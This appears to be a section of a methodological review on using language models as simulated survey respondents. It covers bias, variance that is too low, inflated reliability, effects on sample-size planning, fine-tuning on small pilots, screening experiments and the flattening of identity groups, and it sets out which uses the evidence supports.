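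On a question about confidence in the government's oversight of vaccine safety, the formal prompts brought two of the three models' distributions closer to the human one. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged over the positions of the party label, they raised kappa by 0.046 but also raised the Wasserstein distance from the human distribution by 0.036.

Kappa can rise even when errors grow. Suppose the human answers have a variance of 1, the predictions have the right mean and a correlation of 0.4 with the answers, and the spread ratio is 0.2. Kappa is then 0.15 and the mean squared error is 0.88. Stretching the predictions to a spread ratio of 1 adds no information about anyone, but it raises kappa to 0.40 and the mean squared error to 1.20. In eight of the 23 comparisons where kappa rose, including Claude's, the mean squared error rose too.

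The effects of a prompt may also change over time. When the researchers repeated some of the tests one to two months later, kappa stayed about the same for each prompt, but some of the predicted distributions shifted. A developer who relies on a reworded prompt therefore needs to check both individual agreement and the distribution against human answers, and to repeat the check when the model changes.

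## Which uses the evidence supports

A change that improves one kind of fidelity but harms another can be worthwhile if the task doesn't depend on the kind it harms. Someone choosing between two question wordings can tolerate errors that would ruin an election poll. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, argues that more ambitious claims need more evidence. A model that only sorts texts into categories has to agree with human coders, while one that stands in for a population has to reproduce that population's answers in aggregate.

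The table applies this principle to six uses. Every test needs human answers that the model has not seen.

| Use | What has to be right | Test to pass first |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating a population average | Item means | Smaller error than the human survey it would replace |
| Estimating shares of opinion | Response distributions | As close to the human answers as a second human sample of the required size |
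| Comparing groups | Gaps between groups and spread within them | More accurate than giving every group the overall distribution |
| Screening experiments | Ranking of effects | Larger predicted effects where people show one than where they don't |
| Filling in one person's missing answers | That person's deviations | Smaller error than the item mean and a regression on the person's other answers |
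| Standing in for a named person | Nearly every answer | Accuracy close to that person's own consistency on a retest |

### Averages and shares of opinion

The general-purpose models that Bang and colleagues tested provided as much information per question as 6 to 23 human respondents. That may be enough to choose between two drafts of a question, but not to report what people in a country think.

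Simulating more people doesn't remove a model's bias. Suppose 50% of a population supports a policy, but a simulator puts support at 56%. With 10,000 simulated respondents, the usual margin of error is about one point, but the estimate is off by six. *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) points out that standard errors calculated from simulated answers leave out this bias. Rectification can remove it, but requires new human answers.

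In the Dutch panel study by Jia and colleagues, simulated distributions were closest to the real ones on family, politics and religion, and furthest from them on personality, social life and leisure. When GPT-5.4 was given a profile and relevant earlier answers, its average distance from the human distributions was 0.31 (0 is a perfect match), compared with 0.53 without a persona. Some of this improvement may come from more varied prompts, because the version without a persona answered the same prompt 500 times.

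Jia and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which of 132,887 simulated answers would be correct. The strongest predictor was how much people's answers to the question varied, and simulators did best where people largely agreed. This is partly to be expected, since guessing the most common answer also works best on such questions. When the researchers left out information about the human answers, the number of options and a yes-or-no format still helped predict which answers would be correct. A survey designer could use these two features to decide which questions most need human testing.

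### Planning a study from answers that vary too little

Suppose a treatment raises the average answer by 0.5 and the answers in each group have a standard deviation of 1, so the effect size (Cohen's d) is 0.5. A study then needs about 64 people per group to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result (80% power).

If a simulator predicts the difference correctly but has a spread ratio of 0.5, a real effect size of 0.5 appears to be 1.0, and the planned sample falls to 17 per group. A study of that size would have only about a 29% chance of detecting the real effect. Confidence intervals calculated from the simulated answers would also be half as wide as they should be.

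The planned sample shrinks roughly with the square of the spread ratio. *Plausible but Not Valid* reports that the median model's spread ratio was 0.55 on items about work performance and 0.47 on items about engagement at work. If the difference between groups were correct, a study planned from one such item would have about 30% of the sample it needs for work performance and 22% for engagement. The shortfall would be smaller for a total score across many items, because the models' answers to different items are too strongly correlated, which widens the spread of the totals.

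Small pilot studies with people can mislead too. *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation* (2026) gives the example of a treatment that appears to raise survival by four percentage points in a pilot, when the true effect is one point. The study would then need 16 times as many participants as planned. It is safer to base the sample size on the smallest effect worth detecting and a standard deviation from earlier human data.

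### Whether a person's answers fit together

Researchers often add up answers to several items to get one score, or test whether one attitude explains another. These analyses need a model's answers to relate to one another as people's answers do, which comparing one item at a time can't test. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė examined these relationships in two audits, published in August and October 2026. They gave each model 11 facts about each of 100 Lithuanian employees and asked for answers to 68 items on performance, engagement and attitudes to change.

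The table gives results from the October audit. Reliability here means how consistently the items in a scale agree. Factor structure describes which items rise and fall together, and a match of 1 is perfect. The last row shows how well a regression trained on either real or simulated employees predicts real employees' performance from their attitudes and engagement.

| | Real employees | Median of 47 chat models |
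|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between items | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Variance explained by one general factor | 28% | 49% |
| Reliability (Cronbach's α) | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Match to the human factor structure | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Variance in performance predicted (R²) | 0.28 | 0.10 |

The higher reliability is a fault because simulated employees who are positive about one thing tend to be positive about everything, which would make a questionnaire under development look more reliable than it is. The models also produced relationships absent from the human data. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested seven indirect effects, in which one attitude influences another through a third, that were absent among the real employees. The median model showed two of them.

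Drawing answers at random from a model's probabilities can make this problem worse. The October audit included 14 "decision models", which return a probability for every point on a scale. Random draws brought each item's distribution closer to the human one but weakened the pattern of correlations between items. The software drew each answer separately, so an employee's answers could be related only through the employee's profile.

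A single overall score can hide these faults. On a similarity score from 0 to 1, the best chat model reached 0.81, about the same as a Gaussian copula fitted to other employees (0.82). When the researchers compared every sample with the 100 profiled employees alone, the best model scored 0.84 and a second sample of 100 real people averaged 0.79. The score therefore can't distinguish the best models from people at this sample size. But in the August audit, a simple classifier distinguished every model's answers from human ones almost perfectly.

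In eight of ten product lines, the newest release scored lower than its predecessor, and five of the drops were larger than sampling noise could explain. For example, GPT-5.5 scored 0.61 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.51. A developer should therefore repeat the tests after every model update. Both audits used one small Lithuanian sample and general-purpose chat models, so they don't show how a model fine-tuned on survey answers would perform.

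### Fine-tuning on a small pilot study

A researcher with a few dozen pilot participants could fine-tune a model on their answers and simulate the rest of the study. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity*. They used an unreleased dataset from an experiment in which 929 Americans played robbers. Participants read an announcement about new security at two beaches with treasure. They estimated the chances that the security was at the first beach, the second or both, then chose which beach to rob, if either.

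The experiment had eight conditions. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a quarter of the participants from one, four or all eight conditions, chosen either at random or evenly across ethnic groups. The smallest training sets contained about 30 people. The table compares two of the six fine-tuned models with GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning. Its last two rows concern the regressions that the original researchers used to test their hypotheses.

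| | People | Untuned GPT-4.1 | Random sample, one condition | Balanced sample, four conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different combinations of beliefs | 340 | 19 | 374 | 278 |
| Significant coefficients reproduced | – | 2 of 8 | 0 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| False positives | – | 5 of 6 | 1 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

Fine-tuning made the model's beliefs much more varied and at least halved the distance from the human distributions. It also made choices more consistent with beliefs. The untuned model nearly always robbed the beach it considered most likely to be protected. People did this 24.7% of the time, and the models trained on all eight conditions did it about 24% of the time.

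None of the models reliably reproduced the regression results. The model with the most varied beliefs reproduced none of the significant coefficients, so variety was a poor guide to whether the simulated data would support the right conclusions. The best model missed three real relationships and produced three false ones. The simulated sample also appears to include people whose data were used for training, which would make the test easier for the models trained on more conditions.

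Wang, Hunt and colleagues recommend such models for refining questionnaires and planning sample sizes, but not for replacing participants. The evidence for using them to plan sample sizes is weak. A pilot with thirty participants already estimates the standard deviation with a standard error of about 13%, and the models' effect sizes are unreliable because of errors in the coefficients. Using the simulated answers to test the survey and its analysis code is safer, because mistakes at that stage need not affect the final results.

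### Screening experiments

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of combining simulated and human experiments. A researcher can validate a simulator on some studies and then trust it on others, or simulate many possible studies and run the most promising ones with people. The first approach can't confirm a hypothesis, because success on past studies doesn't rule out bias in a new one. In the second approach, people still provide the final evidence.

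The evidence makes a good case for using language models to screen ideas when ideas are plentiful and participants are expensive. A simulation can reveal confusing instructions or help researchers choose among dozens of designs, and a human study can then show whether a simulated result was wrong. Schröder and colleagues reject language models as participants but accept them for pilot testing and refining materials. Fine-tuning strengthens the case. For example, Chiron, a model fine-tuned by Ye and colleagues, predicted the direction of most effects in new experiments and found far fewer false effects than general-purpose models did.

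Statistical significance in simulated results is a poor basis for choosing which ideas to keep. Hullman and colleagues cite an analysis of 156 experiments in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant effects in up to 83% of cases where people showed none. If both figures applied to the same model, testing ten real effects and ten absent ones would give about eight significant results in each group. Ranking ideas by the size of the predicted effect may work better. The correlation between simulated and human effect sizes was roughly 0.5 in that collection and roughly 0.85 in another of 70 survey experiments, although the models overestimated the effects.

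*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) proposes abandoning a simulator if its estimated bias is at least as large as the smallest effect of interest. This is a sensible minimum requirement, but estimating the bias requires human data from similar studies. The paper also proposes rejecting models whose answers have more than ten times the variance of human answers, but this check would miss the more common problem of answers that vary too little.

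If researchers use a simulator to screen ideas, follow-up studies with people can't catch the real effects it wrongly rejects, because nobody runs those studies. A model trained on past findings may also favor ideas that resemble them. Running a few of the rejected studies, chosen at random, would help show how often the screening misses real effects.

### Comparing groups and speaking for them

Models can reproduce some group differences well. In the August audit, changing an employee's profile only in whether it described a manager shifted the models' answers by an average of 0.49 human standard deviations, close to the difference of 0.46 between real managers and other employees. Changing the employee's gender shifted the answers by 0.06, and the human data showed no clear gender difference. Jia and colleagues found that accuracy was similar across gender, age and household type in the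 Dutch panel.

These results don't carry over to every group or topic. Ratto found that models predicted specific groups' answers less accurately than the overall survey average, and Ziaei found a much greater loss of spread in some countries than in others. Researchers therefore have to test a model on the groups and topics they study, including how well it reproduces the disagreement within each group.

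Critics also object that simulators can misrepresent the people they replace. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 identities defined by race, gender, age or disability. Participants wrote answers in their own words, either as members of a group or as outsiders imagining its members' views.

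When models were asked what life in America was like for a person with impaired vision, their answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to group members' own answers in 18 of 24 comparisons. The same was true in 16 of 24 comparisons for a non-binary person and 23 of 24 for a White person. GPT-4, speaking as someone with impaired vision, explained its views on immigration partly by saying that it couldn't see images of the border. The researchers argue that online text seldom identifies its author's group, so a model learns what people write about a group more readily than what the group's members write.

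The models' answers within each group were also too similar on nearly every measure. Across 100 replies, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically covered only three of five answer categories. People categorized their own replies, while GPT-3.5 categorized the models', so the method may explain part of the difference between them. But the models' wording was also less varied than people's. Raising GPT-4's temperature made its replies incoherent before they became as varied in meaning as people's.

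Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson connect these errors to a history of outsiders speaking for marginalized groups. Caretakers, for example, have promoted medical treatment for autism while many autistic people wanted accommodation and less stigma. A simulator that repeats outsiders' assumptions could likewise appear to include a group while hiding what its members want.

The experiments used models from 2023, and newer or specially trained ones may do better. The researchers attribute flattening to training with cross-entropy, although a model minimizes cross-entropy by matching the full distribution. Their criticism excludes models trained on text linked to its author's identity, which includes models fine-tuned on survey answers. Such training addresses the proposed cause of misportrayal but doesn't guarantee equal accuracy across groups. In the robbery experiment, training on equal numbers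 of participants from each ethnic group did not consistently improve accuracy for minorities, and the models remained closest to White participants.

Replacing people with models also excludes them from research that may affect them, and better accuracy would not fix that. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson are less concerned about pilot studies and about simulations meant only to collect a wide range of reactions. When they tested such simulations, personas without race, gender or age produced at least as wide a range as demographic ones. Someone testing an app for unexpected problems can therefore often do so without asking a model to represent a demographic group.

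### Missing answers and named people

Filling in a missing answer is easier than predicting answers to a new question, because the researcher has other people's answers to the same question. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė cite work by Kim and Lee in which a fine-tuned model predicted missing survey answers well but did worse on questions nobody had answered. A simulator needs to beat a regression that uses the same human data. Even then, filling every gap with the most likely answer would reduce the spread of answers. Analysts can avoid this by filling each gap several times with random draws and including the differences between the results in their standard errors.

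Demographic facts alone are rarely enough to predict an individual's answers. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė scored the 14 decision models' probabilities against each employee's real answers, every model did worse than a baseline that used only the share of 163 other employees who gave each answer. A regression on the same profile facts improved on that baseline by only 1.0%.

Using a model to stand in for a named person requires much stronger evidence. On average, Park and colleagues' fine-tuned model predicted people's survey answers nearly as accurately as the people repeated their own answers. That average doesn't show how accurate the model is for any one person. If someone withholds 20 answers for a test and the model gets 75% of them right, the standard error is about 10 percentage points. Reducing it to two points would take more than 400 answers.

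The average is least informative about unusual people, since Jia and colleagues found the lowest accuracy for respondents with rare answer patterns. In Park and colleagues' games for real money, simulated choices were only weakly related to people's actual choices, so success on surveys doesn't establish that a simulator can make someone's decisions.
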